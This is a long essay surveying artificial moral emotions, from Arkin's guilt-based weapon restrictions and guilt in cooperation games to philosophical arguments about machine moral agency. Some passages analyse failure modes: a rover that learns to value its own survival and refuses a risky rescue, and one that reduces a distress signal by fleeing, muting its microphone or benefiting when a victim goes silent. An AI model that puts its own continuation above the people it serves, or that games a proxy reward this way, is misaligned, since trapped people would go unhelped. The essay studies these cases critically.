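*An ethical adaptor* (Arkin and Ulam, 2009) describes a program that uses guilt to change a robot's behaviour during a mission, with the battlefield as the example. In *Moral Emotions for Robots*, Arkin explains the choice of guilt by noting that psychologists recognise it as a source of constructive change. Unlike shame, which condemns the whole self, guilt concerns a single act and so leaves room to do better next time.

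The adaptor works alongside an "ethical governor", which checks every planned attack against rules drawn from the laws of war and can veto it. The adaptor deals with attacks that passed this check and then went wrong. Arkin, Ulam and Wagner (2016), in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, set out how it works:

1. Before firing, the robot estimates the harm the attack will do to civilians, friendly troops and buildings.
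2. Afterwards, it estimates the actual harm from its own sensors and from reports by people on the ground.
3. If the actual harm exceeds the estimate by more than a set tolerance, the robot's guilt rises. Criticism from an operator also raises it.
4. Each class of weapon has a guilt threshold, which is lowest for the most destructive weapons. When guilt passes a threshold, the robot loses that class for the rest of the mission.
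5. At the maximum level, the robot loses all its weapons but can still do reconnaissance.

Guilt never falls during a mission, though an operator can override the adaptor and take responsibility for doing so. The amount of guilt that an attack adds is

guilt = a × (β − θ)

where β is the weighted sum of four kinds of harm, θ is a threshold set for each robot, and a is a factor that reduces guilt on important missions. It is 1 for a mission of low military necessity, 0.75 for a medium one and 0.5 for a high one. Arkin and Ulam adapted the formula from a psychological model of how likely a person is to feel guilty.

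In one simulated mission, an unmanned helicopter armed with guided bombs, missiles and a chain gun patrolled between two areas. It bombed an enemy unit, with no expected harm to civilians. Ground troops then found two dead civilians, and the helicopter detected a badly damaged building. The mission was of medium necessity, and θ was evidently zero.

| Kind of harm | Weight | Amount | Guilt added |
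|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly casualties | ∞ | 0 | 0 |
| Civilian casualties | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Civilian casualties beyond what the target justified | 50 | 1 | 37.5 |
| Building damage beyond what the target justified | 25 | 1 | 18.75 |

Two people died, but the excess casualties counted as 1 because the robot underestimated them by one step on a scale of severity. The total of 57.75 disabled the bombs. The helicopter then attacked its next target with a missile and caused more civilian casualties than it estimated, which raised the total to the maximum of 100 and disabled its remaining weapons.

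Arkin and colleagues present the simulation only as a proof of concept. They chose the numbers arbitrarily and state that "guilt" refers to a variable and doesn't imply that the robot feels anything. The simulation shows that the program does what they designed it to do. The mission would have gone the same way under a rule that disabled the bombs after one bad misjudgement and everything else after two.

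### Guilt without understanding

The guilt variable mostly measures how wrong the robot's forecast was. Only 1.5 of the 57.75 points came from the deaths themselves, and the rest came from harm beyond what the robot had expected and allowed for. If the helicopter had correctly predicted the two deaths and the governor had still permitted the attack, the helicopter's self-assessment would have added no guilt.

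The robot's guilt also depends on what it finds out, because it registers no guilt for harm it can't detect. Without the report from the ground, the helicopter would have had information only about the building, and its guilt would have been 18.75.

A person who felt guilty about the first attack might decide not to bomb targets near houses. The helicopter makes its second attack with a smaller weapon but the same faulty method of estimating harm. Arkin and colleagues planned a review after each mission that would add new prohibitions, but they hadn't yet implemented it. The adaptor's guilt changes what the robot can do without changing how it judges a situation. It is closer to a safety budget than to an emotion in the functional sense, because it doesn't affect attention or learning and doesn't fade by itself.

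The infinite weight would also break a program that copied the formula literally. Zero times infinity is undefined, and standard computer arithmetic returns "not a number" for it. Any test of whether that result exceeds a threshold is false, so the program would never disable a weapon. Replacing the infinite weight with a separate rule for friendly casualties solves the problem.

Arkin and Ulam believed their methods would extend to other settings, such as care of the elderly, and to other moral emotions, such as compassion. Arkin later expressed the same hope for robots that look after children. *Competing Ethical Frameworks Mediated by Moral Emotions in HRI* (Arkin, Borenstein and Wagner, 2019) described a three-year project on how robots can reconcile ethical frameworks that lead to different answers.

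The adaptor is designed on the assumption that doing less is safer, which is reasonable for a robot with bombs. It would work badly on a rover that uses a jack to lift slabs off people. Suppose lifting a slab has a 5% chance of injuring the person beneath it, while leaving it in place has a 60% chance of killing them. If the rover injures someone and the adaptor disables the jack, the next person faces a 60% chance of death instead of a 5% chance of injury. The rover's guilt would have to change how it lifts, for example by making it go more slowly, check for movement, or ask a rescuer to watch.

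### When guilt pays

Guilt may also help machines cooperate with each other. Suppose two agencies each send a rover into the same building. On every floor, each rover can share its map with the other, which takes time, or keep the map to itself. If both share, each saves 3 minutes. If neither shares, each saves 1 minute by other means. If only one shares, it saves nothing and the other saves 5 minutes.

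This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting (here, keeping its map) whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Guilt can change this by reducing the reward for defecting. If a rover receives a guilt penalty of 3 for keeping its map from one that shares, it ends up with 5 − 3 = 2, less than the 3 it would get by sharing. Any penalty above 2 makes exploiting a cooperator less rewarding than sharing.

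The same guilt is harmful when the other rover never shares. Keeping the map is then worth 1 − 3 = −2 and sharing is worth 0, so the guilty rover gives its map away on every floor and gets nothing back.

Pereira, Lenaerts and colleagues (2017), in *Social Manifestation of Guilt Leads to Stable Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, asked whether guilt could spread in a population of agents that play this game repeatedly and tend to copy whoever scores well. An agent's guilt is a counter that goes up by one with each offence. When the counter reaches the agent's threshold, the agent punishes itself by paying the guilt cost, which comes off its actual score. Besides agents that always cooperate, the population contains three types:

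- Shameless defectors always defect and never feel guilty.
- Guilty defectors pay the guilt cost every time they defect, but carry on defecting.
- Repenters defect once, pay the cost and then cooperate.

Pereira and colleagues compared unconditional guilt, which follows every defection, with conditional guilt, which an agent feels only if its partner cooperated or also showed guilt. The total scores below use the rovers' payoffs, ten floors and a guilt cost of 3.

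| Pairing | Unconditional guilt | Conditional guilt |
|---|---|---|
| Two repenters | 25 each | 25 each |
| Repenter and shameless defector | −2 and 46 | 10 each |
| Repenter and guilty defector | −2 and 16 | −2 and 16 |

Repenters who feel guilt unconditionally always lose to shameless defectors, however much guilt reduces their payoff. If their guilt is conditional, they stop being generous to partners who show no remorse, so shameless defectors have nobody to exploit.

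Conditional guilt still needs a penalty of the right size. Pereira and colleagues derive a lower and an upper limit from four rewards: T for exploiting a cooperator, R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection and S for being exploited. In a large population, a single repenter is more likely to take over a group of guilty defectors than a single guilty defector is to take over a group of repenters if the guilt penalty is above (T + P − R − S)/2. The same is true for shameless defectors if the penalty is below (R − P) times one less than the number of rounds. For the rovers, the lower limit is (5 + 1 − 3 − 0)/2 = 1.5 and the upper limit is 9 × 2 = 18.

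Below 1.5, the guilt penalty is so small that guilty defectors can take it on every floor and still gain from a repenter's maps. Above 18, a single penalty exceeds the gains from nine floors of cooperation. Guilt can therefore spread at a penalty of 1.6, even though exploiting a cooperator once would still bring a net gain. The range is narrower for agents that repent only after several offences. If a rover repents only after its fifth, the upper limit drops to 10.

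These limits come from comparing two strategies at a time, and they overstate how robust guilt is. In simulations with payoffs of 2, 1, 0 and −1, the limits allowed any guilt cost from 1 to 9, but repenters were the most common type only between about 1 and 1.5. This seems to be because, once everyone repents, agents that always cooperate do slightly better, since they never incur the guilt cost, and defectors then return to exploit them. At a guilt cost of 1.1, the population consisted of repenters about two-thirds of the time and shameless defectors about 30% of the time. When Pereira and colleagues doubled the benefit of cooperation relative to its cost, the range in which repenters were most common widened to between about 1 and 5.

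### Must machines feel guilt?

Pereira and Lopes (2020), in *Is It Possible to Program Artificial Emotions?*, draw a much stronger conclusion from models of this kind. They write that the spread of guilt through a simulated population proves that "machines must feel guilt" and that people must program them to be capable of it.

The 2017 results don't support this. Unconditional guilt lost every time, and conditional guilt did well only when its cost was within certain limits. At most, the results show that a particular kind of guilt can help some populations cooperate.

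Justifying the word "must" would also require showing that nothing else works as well, but the population included no agents that reciprocate without guilt. The best-known reciprocating strategy is tit-for-tat, which begins by cooperating and then copies the partner's last move. Two tit-for-tat rovers would save 30 minutes each over ten floors, compared with 25 for two repenters. Against a shameless defector, a tit-for-tat rover would lose a little on the first floor and then stop sharing. A successful repenter already responds to its partner's behavior, so comparing the agents in this population can't separate the benefit of guilt from that of responding to the partner.

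The agents' guilt consists of a counter, a threshold and a deduction from their score. Pereira and colleagues treat emotions in these games as abstract strategies, without a body or any subjective experience. Their result is therefore compatible with the view that no machine has ever felt guilty.

A further problem for software is that a machine can apologize while giving up almost nothing, which corresponds to a low guilt cost in the model. When that cost is 0.5, a guilty defector scores 41 against a repenter, whereas a repenter scores only 27.5 against another repenter. Rovers from different agencies would therefore need amends that involve a real sacrifice and that the other side can check, such as giving up time at a shared charger.

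Evolution may not apply to machines, since designers choose how they behave. But a similar process could happen if agencies kept replacing their rovers' software with whichever version had recently performed best. Guilt that took up too much of a rover's time would then disappear, even if nobody had decided to remove it.

### Guilt among neighbours

Conditional guilt takes extra effort, because an agent has to find out how its partner behaves and whether it shows remorse. *Co-evolution of Social and Non-Social Guilt* (Cimpeanu, Pereira and Han, 2023) adds this effort to the model and compares populations in which everyone meets everyone with networks in which agents meet only their neighbours.

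Unconditional guilt loses when everyone mixes, but it can survive on a network. Suppose half the rovers are repenters with unconditional guilt, half are shameless defectors, and the guilt cost is still 3. If everyone meets everyone, a repenter averages 11.5 per game and a defector 28. If the rovers instead occupy a square grid, each plays its four neighbours, and the two types live on opposite sides of a straight border, the gap nearly closes. A repenter at the border has three repenters and one defector as neighbours, so it scores 3 × 25 − 2 = 73. A defector at the border has one repenter and three defectors as neighbours, so it scores 46 + 3 × 10 = 76. If the guilt cost falls to 2, the repenter leads by 77 to 76.

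Cimpeanu and colleagues found that guilt-prone strategies dominated over a wider range of costs on networks than in mixed populations, which led to significantly more cooperation. This held both on grids and on networks where a few agents have many connections. A fleet of rovers that always work with the same few partners could therefore manage with unconditional guilt and avoid the effort of checking on them, but a fleet that often meets strangers would need to check.

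Their model leaves out accidental mistakes, which matter a lot in a collapsed building. If the radio loses 5% of the maps a rover sends, a rover that shares a map of every floor will seem to refuse at least once in 40% of ten-floor buildings. Its partner needs a way to tell a lost map from a refusal to share before it decides which of them should feel guilty.

### Empathy as a weight on someone else's outcome

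Guilt acts after an agent has done something wrong. Empathic concern can act beforehand, by making another's outcome part of the choice. The simulated agents that Albarracin and colleagues built with active inference do this in the same prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. In these experiments, each agent in effect scores an action as

(1 − λ) × own expected payoff + λ × partner's expected payoff

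where λ is a number from 0, for complete selfishness, to 1, for complete selflessness. The agent also predicts what its partner will do, based on how the game has gone so far.

A rover with λ = 0.5 that expects the other rover to share will also share, because sharing scores 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 3 = 3 and keeping the map scores 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 0 = 2.5. In general, an agent prefers to cooperate if λ is above (1 + p)/5, where p is the probability that its partner will cooperate. The threshold is therefore 0.2 if the partner is certain to defect and 0.4 if it is certain to cooperate.

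A moderately empathic agent can reward selfish partners and exploit generous ones, which is the wrong way round for anyone who wants to encourage cooperation. A rover with λ = 0.3 would keep its map from a partner that shares, because keeping scores 3.5 and sharing scores 3. It would share with a partner that doesn't, because sharing then scores 1.5 and keeping scores 1. The choice changes because a map gives 4 extra minutes to a partner that is keeping its own, but only 3 to one that is sharing.

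Albarracin and colleagues ran games of 100 rounds and averaged the results over 20 repetitions. When both agents had the same λ, they both cooperated in half of the rounds at a λ of about 0.40 and in more than 80% at 0.50. Agents with a high λ quickly returned to cooperating after one of them defected by chance, whereas agents with a low λ got stuck defecting. Cooperation rose at a lower λ when the partner already had a high one. With the partner's λ at 0.5, raising the other agent's from 0.20 to 0.25 increased mutual cooperation from 49% to 72%.

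Agents that did not care about their partners (λ = 0) still mostly defected after learning to predict them. They resemble the psychopathic offenders whose knowledge of right and wrong did not affect their behavior, although the agents are far too simple to explain psychopathy. Looking several moves ahead increased cooperation only when the partner was likely to reciprocate. Cooperation rose greatly with a tit-for-tat player and fell slightly with partners that the agent expected to respond only weakly.

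Unequal concern led to exploitation. When one agent had a λ of 0.6 and the other had a λ of 0, the empathic agent cooperated in every round and the selfish one defected in every round. After 100 rounds, the empathic agent had 0 points and the selfish one had 500. Better predictions couldn't have protected the empathic agent, because it would still have valued its partner's gain even if it knew the partner would defect. A designer could make λ fall after repeated exploitation, so that concern is conditional, as successful guilt is. The rover's λ should fall only towards other machines, because the rover should help a trapped person even though that person can't return the favour.

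A formula with only one partner also leaves out everyone else. Suppose the rover is beside a woman with a broken wrist and has heard a man buried two floors down. Staying is worth 2 to her. Going to him is worth 6 to him and uses battery power that the rover values at 0.5. If λ is 0.6 and the formula includes only the woman, staying scores 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 and leaving scores 0.4 × (−0.5) = −0.2, so the rover stays. If the formula includes everyone the rover knows about, leaving scores −0.2 + 0.6 × 6 = 3.4, so the rover goes to the man. The rover must therefore keep a record of the people it has detected, including people it can no longer hear, or its empathy will cover only whoever is nearest.

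### Seven abilities for a robot that learns right from wrong

In all these designs, somebody chose in advance what the machine would feel guilty about or how much it would care. Balkenius, Cañamero and colleagues (2016), in *Outline of a Sensory-Motor Perspective on Intrinsically Moral Agents*, want robots to acquire their morality from experience instead. They object that rules such as Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics require a robot to understand the rules fully, reason perfectly and perceive every situation accurately. In their view, a moral robot needs seven abilities:

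1. Values of its own, based on the state of its body, so that some things are good or bad for it.
2. Development, so that it takes on values gradually through contact with people, somewhat as a child does.
3. Social emotions such as shame and pride, which follow the same pattern as fear and hope.
4. Learning by observation, so that it doesn't have to hurt someone to discover that hitting is bad.
5. Perception of causes, so that it can tell who was responsible.
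6. Knowledge of consequences, stored as pairs of actions and outcomes that it can also search backwards, from a desired outcome to an action that produces it.
7. Understanding of other people's goals, so that it can tell whether an action helps or hinders them.

The third ability can be described with simple mathematics. An emotional state has four parts, and its value is hope plus relief, minus fear and frustration. Shame is the expectation of social punishment, and pride is the expectation of social reward. The value of the robot's next state is the value of what happened minus the value of what it expected. If the rover expects blame worth −0.6 and receives only −0.2, the difference is +0.4, which is a form of relief. The calculation works less well for praise, because the equation gives a positive value to more praise than expected, which Balkenius and colleagues note can turn into embarrassment.

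The main example is a robot that sees one agent hit another, and the victim cries out. The robot should dislike what it sees, hold the first agent responsible, and reproach or stop it. If the robot learns by trial and error, it can also lower its estimate of the value of hitting, as if it had hit someone itself. With a learning rate of 0.2 and a reaction valued at −1, one observation lowers the estimate from 0 to −0.2.

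Without the later abilities, the rover could be more dangerous than a robot with no moral learning at all. Suppose it watches a rescuer pull a man's leg from under a beam, and the man screams. With only the first four abilities, the rover learns that pulling people is bad. Adding the fifth makes matters worse, because the rover also learns that the rescuer is the sort of person who causes pain. It needs the sixth to connect the pulling with the man being free a minute later, and the seventh to work out, from the way he had been pushing at the beam, that he wanted to be freed.

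Some evidence suggests that parts of the scheme are feasible. Balkenius and colleagues cite an experiment in which people watched simple shapes come to harm and judged which of two actions was more severe. A model based only on physical factors such as force, distance and contact predicted 80% of their choices. In another study, infants of six and ten months watched a figure trying to climb a hill and preferred a character that helped it over one that pushed it down. These results suggest that some moral perception can start from movement alone, but both studies tested people, and the robot is still only a plan.

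A robot can also learn the wrong lesson from watching others. In Albert Bandura's classic experiment, which the paper cites, children who had watched someone attack a doll were more likely to attack it themselves. A robot that learns from everyone's reactions could similarly learn to hit. If the attacker's satisfaction counts as +1 and the victim's pain as −0.8, the robot would rate hitting as slightly good. Balkenius and colleagues also acknowledge that the robot might think less of the victim for being hit, instead of sympathising.

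Starting from the robot's own body creates another difficulty, because what harms a machine often doesn't harm a person, and vice versa. Thick dust may barely affect the rover, but it can suffocate a trapped person. A rover that judged people's needs by its own would attend to their temperature and overlook their breathing. Its bodily values can give it a reason to care about harm, but it has to learn what harms people from them or from its designers.

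A robot that develops through experience is also harder to check before use. Balkenius and colleagues expect robots with different histories to acquire different values, which they see as a way to compare moral principles by experiment. Two identical rovers trained by different teams might therefore treat the same victim differently, so a rescue service would have to test each one separately.

### When another's distress becomes something to escape

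Balkenius and colleagues propose that robots should detect people's emotional reactions from their voices, faces, posture and even pupil size, and treat these reactions as rewards and punishments. Combined with a homeostatic reward, this could give a robot something like shared distress. But the robot would be rewarded whenever the distress fell, whether or not it had helped anyone.

Suppose a scream raises the rover's distress to 0.9, and each minute of delay multiplies the value of a reward by 0.9. Freeing the person takes ten minutes and lowers the distress to 0, which is worth 0.9 × 0.9¹⁰ = 0.31. Driving out of earshot takes one minute and lowers the distress to 0.1, which is worth 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, so the rover drives away. It would do even better by turning down its microphone, and it would receive the full 0.9 if the person lost consciousness and stopped screaming.

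The solution is to base the distress on the rover's record of the person's condition instead of on the sound. Driving away then earns nothing, because the record doesn't change with distance, but freeing the person is still worth 0.31. Silence shouldn't improve the record either, since someone who has stopped calling may be in greater danger. The record should improve only when the rover has evidence that the person is safe or a rescuer confirms taking over.

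## Judging whether a machine with artificial emotions is moral

Suppose the rover works as intended. It takes harm to others into account, keeps track of people it can no longer hear, and stays with a trapped man instead of driving out of earshot. Whether this makes it moral depends on the standard used to judge it.

The least demanding standard is acceptable behaviour, which the rover meets if it does what a decent rescuer would do, for whatever reason. Concern is more demanding, because the man's welfare itself must count in the rover's choices, even when helping him requires a sacrifice and nobody is watching. Responsibility means people can rightly praise or blame the rover for what it does. A lift that reopens its doors when they touch someone's hand behaves acceptably, but nobody thinks it cares about the person, and nobody blames the lift itself if it fails.

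In *Moral Emotions for Autonomous Agents*, Gomila and Amengual (2012) similarly distinguish between keeping a robot's behaviour within what is permissible and enabling it to take part in moral life. They illustrate the first problem with Arkin's design for military robots. They argue that to take part in moral life, a robot would need motives of its own, from which moral emotions could arise.

### The argument from feeling

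Many people think that no machine can be moral. A common argument for this has three steps:

1. Morality requires emotion.
2. Emotion requires feeling.
3. Machines feel nothing.

The argument that morality requires emotion, and that emotion must be felt, is weaker than it looks because "emotion" can mean two things. If it means a functional state, the second step is false, since such a state needn't be felt. If it means a conscious experience, the second step is true by definition, but the first then requires evidence that morality depends on the experience itself.

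Brain research doesn't supply that evidence. Patients with ventromedial damage seem to have lost both a mechanism that assigns value to outcomes and much of the feeling that normally accompanies it. To separate the two, an experimenter would have to remove the feeling of guilt but keep all its effects on attention, learning and choice, and nobody knows how to do that.

The first step also depends on the moral standard. Acceptable behaviour doesn't always need emotion in either sense, because a fixed rule can keep the rover off a loose slab above people. The dispute is about whether concern and responsibility need emotion.

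The third step is plausible for the rover but hard to prove. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, concedes that she can't be certain algorithms feel nothing, but says the same of rocks. She puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims algorithms do feel. She also suggests that feeling may require a biological body, because racing hearts, sweat and goose bumps are part of what makes us feel as we do. *Embodied AI and Artificial Moral Agency* considers whether computers could emulate the metabolic, hormonal and interoceptive processes that may contribute to moral sensitivity. If Man and Damasio's vulnerable robots ever came to feel something, the third step would no longer hold for them.

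### Psychopathic robots and moral appearances

The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh took up this argument in 2010. Robots of the time had no consciousness or feelings, so they could at most follow rules. He compared such robots to psychopaths and considered them dangerous, especially in war. But he thought that engineers might eventually build robots that learn to appear emotional and fully moral. He found this less troubling than it sounds, because human morality relies on appearances too. A rescuer, for example, infers her colleague's compassion from his face, voice and actions.

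The comparison between a rule-following rover and a psychopathic person is weak. Psychopathic people usually know the rules and break them anyway, often for gain or on impulse, and the rover has no desire for gain and no impulses. It can still go wrong by applying a rule in a situation the programmer never imagined, and looking emotional wouldn't help with that.

A more serious objection is that appearing concerned is good evidence of concern only if the same state produces both the appearance and the help. In people, one state usually produces both, but a designer can build the appearance alone. Suppose a rescue team has a rover that is equally likely to be one of two models. The caring model plays a worried tone when a person's welfare is affecting its choice, and the scripted model plays the same tone whenever it detects a scream. If both play it in 90% of emergencies, the chance that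 the team has the caring model is still 50% after they hear the tone.

The rover then stays with a casualty even though its battery is running out. If the caring model does this 80% of the time and the scripted model 10%, the chance that they have the caring model rises from 50% to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.05), or 89%. Choices that go against a machine's own needs are therefore much better evidence of concern than tones or faces.

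Even choices that involve a sacrifice can't show that the rover feels anything. Coeckelbergh could reply that the same is true of people, but the rescuer also has reason to trust her colleague because he has the same kind of brain and body as she does.

### Values or numbers on a list

Véliz argues that no machine can be a moral agent without sentience, the capacity to feel pleasure and pain. She imagines "moral zombies", which donate to charity, protect people, betray them and hurt them just as humans do, but feel nothing. She asks whether they would be moral agents or merely things with moral effects, like hurricanes.

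She argues that a moral agent must respond to reasons, because otherwise it can neither govern itself nor answer to others. In one of her examples, a robot offers to carry someone's heavy shopping. She argues that the robot is only following an instruction. The person's aching arms are not a reason for it, because it has no desires and does not know what aching arms feel like.

People, by contrast, imagine what an action would do to someone, remember what pain is like, and flinch. Véliz follows the philosopher David Hume in thinking that beliefs alone can't move anyone to act morally. Without feeling, a machine's "values" are at most a list of items with numerical weights. The rover fits this description because its concern for people is a weight in a formula.

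Giving the rover drives wouldn't change her mind. She considers the word "drives" misleading, because a program with a goal doesn't feel pulled towards it as a hungry person feels pulled towards food. Greater intelligence wouldn't persuade her either, since a very intelligent system could have almost any goal. She points to psychopathic people, some of whom are highly intelligent but have no moral convictions.

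She claims only that sentience is necessary for moral agency, not that it is enough, so the fact that psychopathic people feel pleasure and pain doesn't contradict her. She also cites evidence that the psychopathic people who tolerate pain best tend to be the most callous.

The argument's weak point is that it infers what any possible agent would need from how people come to care about pain. Véliz accepts that someone who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour, because a general sense of what pain is like is enough. If so, much of the sympathiser's understanding must come from something other than having had the experience.

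### Understanding pain from the outside

In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Semler (2025) builds a detailed reply on this point. She imagines philosophers helping engineers build a robot with everything a moral agent needs except consciousness. The robot would have to act intentionally, have moral concepts, and understand and respond to moral reasons, and she argues that it could do all of this.

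The philosopher Raffaele Rodogno argues that someone without moral emotions would not fully understand "morally wrong". He compares them to a blind woman with a device that measures the frequency of light. She could correctly call a tomato red, but he argues that she would still not grasp how colours affect people's moods. Semler replies that she could learn this from other people, and that it would be odd to say she has no concept of red.

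In the same way, a robot could learn that people in pain want it to stop, that pain changes how they behave, and that causing it is bad. People already reason this way about octopuses. Most of us can see why it is wrong to make one suffer, though we have no idea what its suffering is like.

Semler takes her test of understanding from the philosopher Alison Hills. Someone who understands why an action is wrong can follow an explanation, give one in their own words, and draw the right conclusion about a similar case. The rover fails this test because it can calculate that a shortcut over a loose slab isn't worth taking, but can't explain why dropping debris on a person is worse than dropping it on a parked car. If someone's guide dog is under the slab, the dog doesn't affect the calculation unless a programmer has added it to the formula. The rover therefore isn't a moral agent on Semler's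 account either, though better engineering might give it the understanding it lacks.

A defender of Véliz can point out that everyone in Semler's examples has felt something. Perhaps people can extend their understanding to octopuses because they have some experience of suffering themselves. Semler admits that nothing known to exist has moral understanding without consciousness, so her claim is partly speculative. She argues well that the other side needs to explain why feeling is essential, but she hasn't shown that anyone could build the robot she describes.

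Functionalists about morality make the stronger claim that anything organised to do all that a moral agent does is a moral agent, because that is all the term means. In 2004, Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders defended a related idea, which they called "mind-less morality". They called an agent "accountable" if it is the source of a good or evil action, and "responsible" only if it also has the right intentions.

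Functionalism makes it too easy to mistake a small part of an emotion's functional organisation for the whole. A guilt variable that disables weapons does only a little of what guilt does in a person. Véliz also doubts that anyone will build a full equivalent, because instructions only stand in for moral reasons. A robot told not to make people cry would refuse to vaccinate children. Its programmer can add an exception for vaccination, but there will always be other exceptions missing. Semler answers that this is a problem with writing rules, and that a machine without consciousness doesn't have to follow written rules.

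In *Moral sensitivity and the limits of artificial moral agents*, Graff (2024) argues that people can learn properly from moral examples because they share a form of life. He therefore thinks that machines are unlikely to become fully competent, but may be competent in restricted areas of public morality. Deciding whom to rescue first might be one such area if the rescue service has agreed on criteria, but deciding whether to tell a trapped woman that her husband has died probably isn't.

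### Acting on reasons alone

Rationalists doubt that morality needs emotion even in people. Kantians, for example, hold that an agent should follow the moral law whatever it wants or feels. This fits the experience of doing something out of duty when we would rather not. Rationalists can also point out that feelings often favour the people who are closest to us or most like us.

Studying people who lack empathy might show who is right, but the evidence is ambiguous. The philosopher Jeanette Kennett argued in 2002 that autistic people lack empathy but still deliberate and judge morally. Elisa Aaltola replied using an account in which autistic people have difficulty working out what others feel but readily share their feelings, while psychopathic people readily work out what others feel but have difficulty sharing it. She concludes that sharing feelings is what matters for morality. Semler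 objects that psychopathic people also have trouble governing themselves rationally, which might explain their behaviour equally well.

The hardest problem for rationalists is motivation. The rover could label a shortcut as wrong and still take it if it gave too little weight to harm to others, and a follower of Hume will say that this weight functions as a desire. Semler can accept this, because she defines a desire by how it combines with beliefs to produce action. In a machine, a rationalist's commitment to reasons and a functional emotion may differ little in practice, since both make a moral conclusion affect what the machine does.

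A Kantian would still object that the designer chose the weight, whereas a moral agent imposes the law on itself. Véliz similarly says that a killer robot can't think over its actions and become a pacifist. A rescue service might not want its rover to have that kind of autonomy, because the rover could then reject its purpose for bad reasons as well as good ones.

### A soldier without fear or anger

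Arkin's earlier argument for military robots was that they would lack the fear, anger and desire for revenge that sometimes lead soldiers to kill civilians. A robot doesn't have to put its own survival first, so it can wait to see whether someone in a doorway is armed, when a frightened soldier might shoot. Arkin compared robots with real soldiers under extreme stress, not with ideal ones, which makes his claim much easier to defend. His argument also fits with the guilt he designed for robots, since that guilt can only restrain them.

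His argument is about how fear affects soldiers, and a designer can keep some of those effects and leave out others. The rover's alarm, for example, makes it more careful without making it panic. So the argument supports leaving out panic and revenge, but it doesn't support leaving out every functional emotion.

Human Rights Watch objects in *Losing Humanity* (2012) that fully autonomous weapons would also lack the human qualities that help to protect civilians, such as compassion. It is an empirical question whether removing fear would save more civilians than removing compassion would kill, and the answer probably depends on the soldiers, the robot and the kind of fighting.

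Other critics argue that it would be wrong to let a machine decide to kill someone even if it made fewer mistakes than a person would. Arkin's argument doesn't address this objection, because it is about how well robots would behave. *Robots and Respect* reviews two rounds of debate between Arkin and his critics, then examines the intuition behind the objection. It concludes that the case for calling autonomous weapons evil in themselves is weaker than critics have sometimes claimed, but strong enough to support a ban.

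### Who answers for a broken leg?

Suppose the rover lifts a slab too quickly and breaks a man's leg. Véliz thinks blaming the rover would do harm, because the people who designed, commissioned and supervised it could then escape blame. Punishing it by taking away its freedom would be only for show, since it doesn't value freedom. Human Rights Watch similarly argues that if nobody can be held accountable for what a weapon does, the law is less able to deter future violations.

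*Are current AIs moral agents?* agrees with Véliz that today's systems are not moral agents, but rejects her claim that moral agency requires sentience. It argues instead that moral agents must be able to bear responsibility, and that current AIs can't do so on any of three major accounts of responsibility.

The robot that Semler imagines could do better than the rover by recognising that it had done wrong, explaining why and offering to compensate the man. But it would need something to compensate him with. A company isn't conscious either, but it has money and conscious members who can be ashamed of what it did. The rover has neither, so the rescue service should decide before the first mission which people will answer for its mistakes.

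Semler (2025), in *Moral Agents Unlike Us*, asks what should happen if developers create genuine moral agents without consciousness. She argues that people should still sometimes prefer a human decision-maker, even if the machine reasons equally well. Humans can be wronged and feel emotions, while the machines would have at most functional equivalents of emotions. She thinks this difference matters in some decisions involving relationships or certain kinds of responsibility. Parents might reasonably want a person to decide when to stop searching for their daughter, even if the rover would stop at the same moment.

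The need for artificial moral agents isn't obvious. *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (van Wynsberghe and Robbins, 2018) examines the usual reasons for making them, including preventing harm and earning public trust. Paul Formosa and Malcolm Ryan published a rebuttal in 2020, and *A neo-aristotelian perspective on the need for artificial moral agents (AMAs)* (Sison and Redín, 2021) assesses both sides. For the rover, preventing harm is a good reason to want acceptable behaviour, and perhaps functional concern, but not a reason to want a machine that people can blame.

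### When a robot looks after itself

A robot with emotions could also behave worse than one without them. Man and Damasio want robots to have self-preservation as a goal, but a rescue robot sometimes has to risk itself. Suppose entering a room raises a trapped person's chance of survival by 20 percentage points but has a 50% chance of destroying the robot. If a life counts as 1 and the robot as w, the robot should enter only if 0.2 is greater than 0.5w, so w must be below 0.4.

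The team can estimate a fair value for w. If losing the rover would mean saving 0.1 fewer people elsewhere, on average, then w should be 0.1 and the rover should go in. But if the rover's needs have taught it to value its own survival at 0.5, it will stay outside. The team should therefore base w on the rover's usefulness to other people and prevent the rover's learning from changing w.

A machine can protect itself without emotion. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that a sufficiently capable system will tend to protect itself and acquire resources because this helps it achieve its goals. Building in a need to survive gives the machine a second reason to do both.

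A robot that cares about people may care about some more than others. If a rover learns what matters from one team's reactions, it may respond faster to that team's members than to strangers. The rescue service can test for this by playing the same distress call in different voices and languages and comparing the rover's response times.

### Being misled by a worried voice

People may trust or love a machine because it seems to care about them. Li and colleagues report that critics call artificial emotion a "relational illusion". They cite the sociologist Sherry Turkle's warning that emotional robots offer companionship without friendship, which may lead people to forget the value of human company. They also describe a concern about "moral mimesis", in which a machine imitates a moral agent and uses the emotions it detects in people to influence their values and decisions without their noticing.

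*Social Robots and Society* reports that some ethics researchers believe treating a robot as if it had human qualities leads to various forms of deception, while others, along with some roboticists, think it can be useful or fitting. Both can be right about the rover. A calm voice may keep a trapped man from panicking, even if he doesn't believe the rover is fond of him. But if the voice says "I won't leave you" when the controller will make the rover leave once its battery runs low, he is relying on a false promise.

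As a partial remedy, Li and colleagues suggest logging and reporting the internal variables that influence a decision and making the robot's expressions match its behaviour. The rover would then only say it was staying while its controller had committed it to stay, and it would warn the man before that changed. Its expressions would accurately show what it was going to do, but this wouldn't stop him from imagining feelings behind them.

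### Machines that might suffer

If a machine really felt emotions, its designers would have created something that could suffer. In *Artificial Suffering*, Metzinger (2021) calls for a global ban until 2050 on research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it. He fears an "explosion of negative phenomenology", a vast increase in experiences that the machines would avoid if they could.

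The fear depends on the number of machines as well as on the probability that they can suffer. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance that a certain controller can suffer, and ten million robots run it. The expected number of suffering robots is 10,000, but because the copies are identical, probably either none of them can suffer or all ten million can. Metzinger thinks nobody can calculate the real probability, because no good theory of consciousness or suffering applies to machines. He considers it unethical to risk suffering on this scale without knowing how likely it is.

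He lists four conditions that a system must meet in order to suffer:

- It is conscious.
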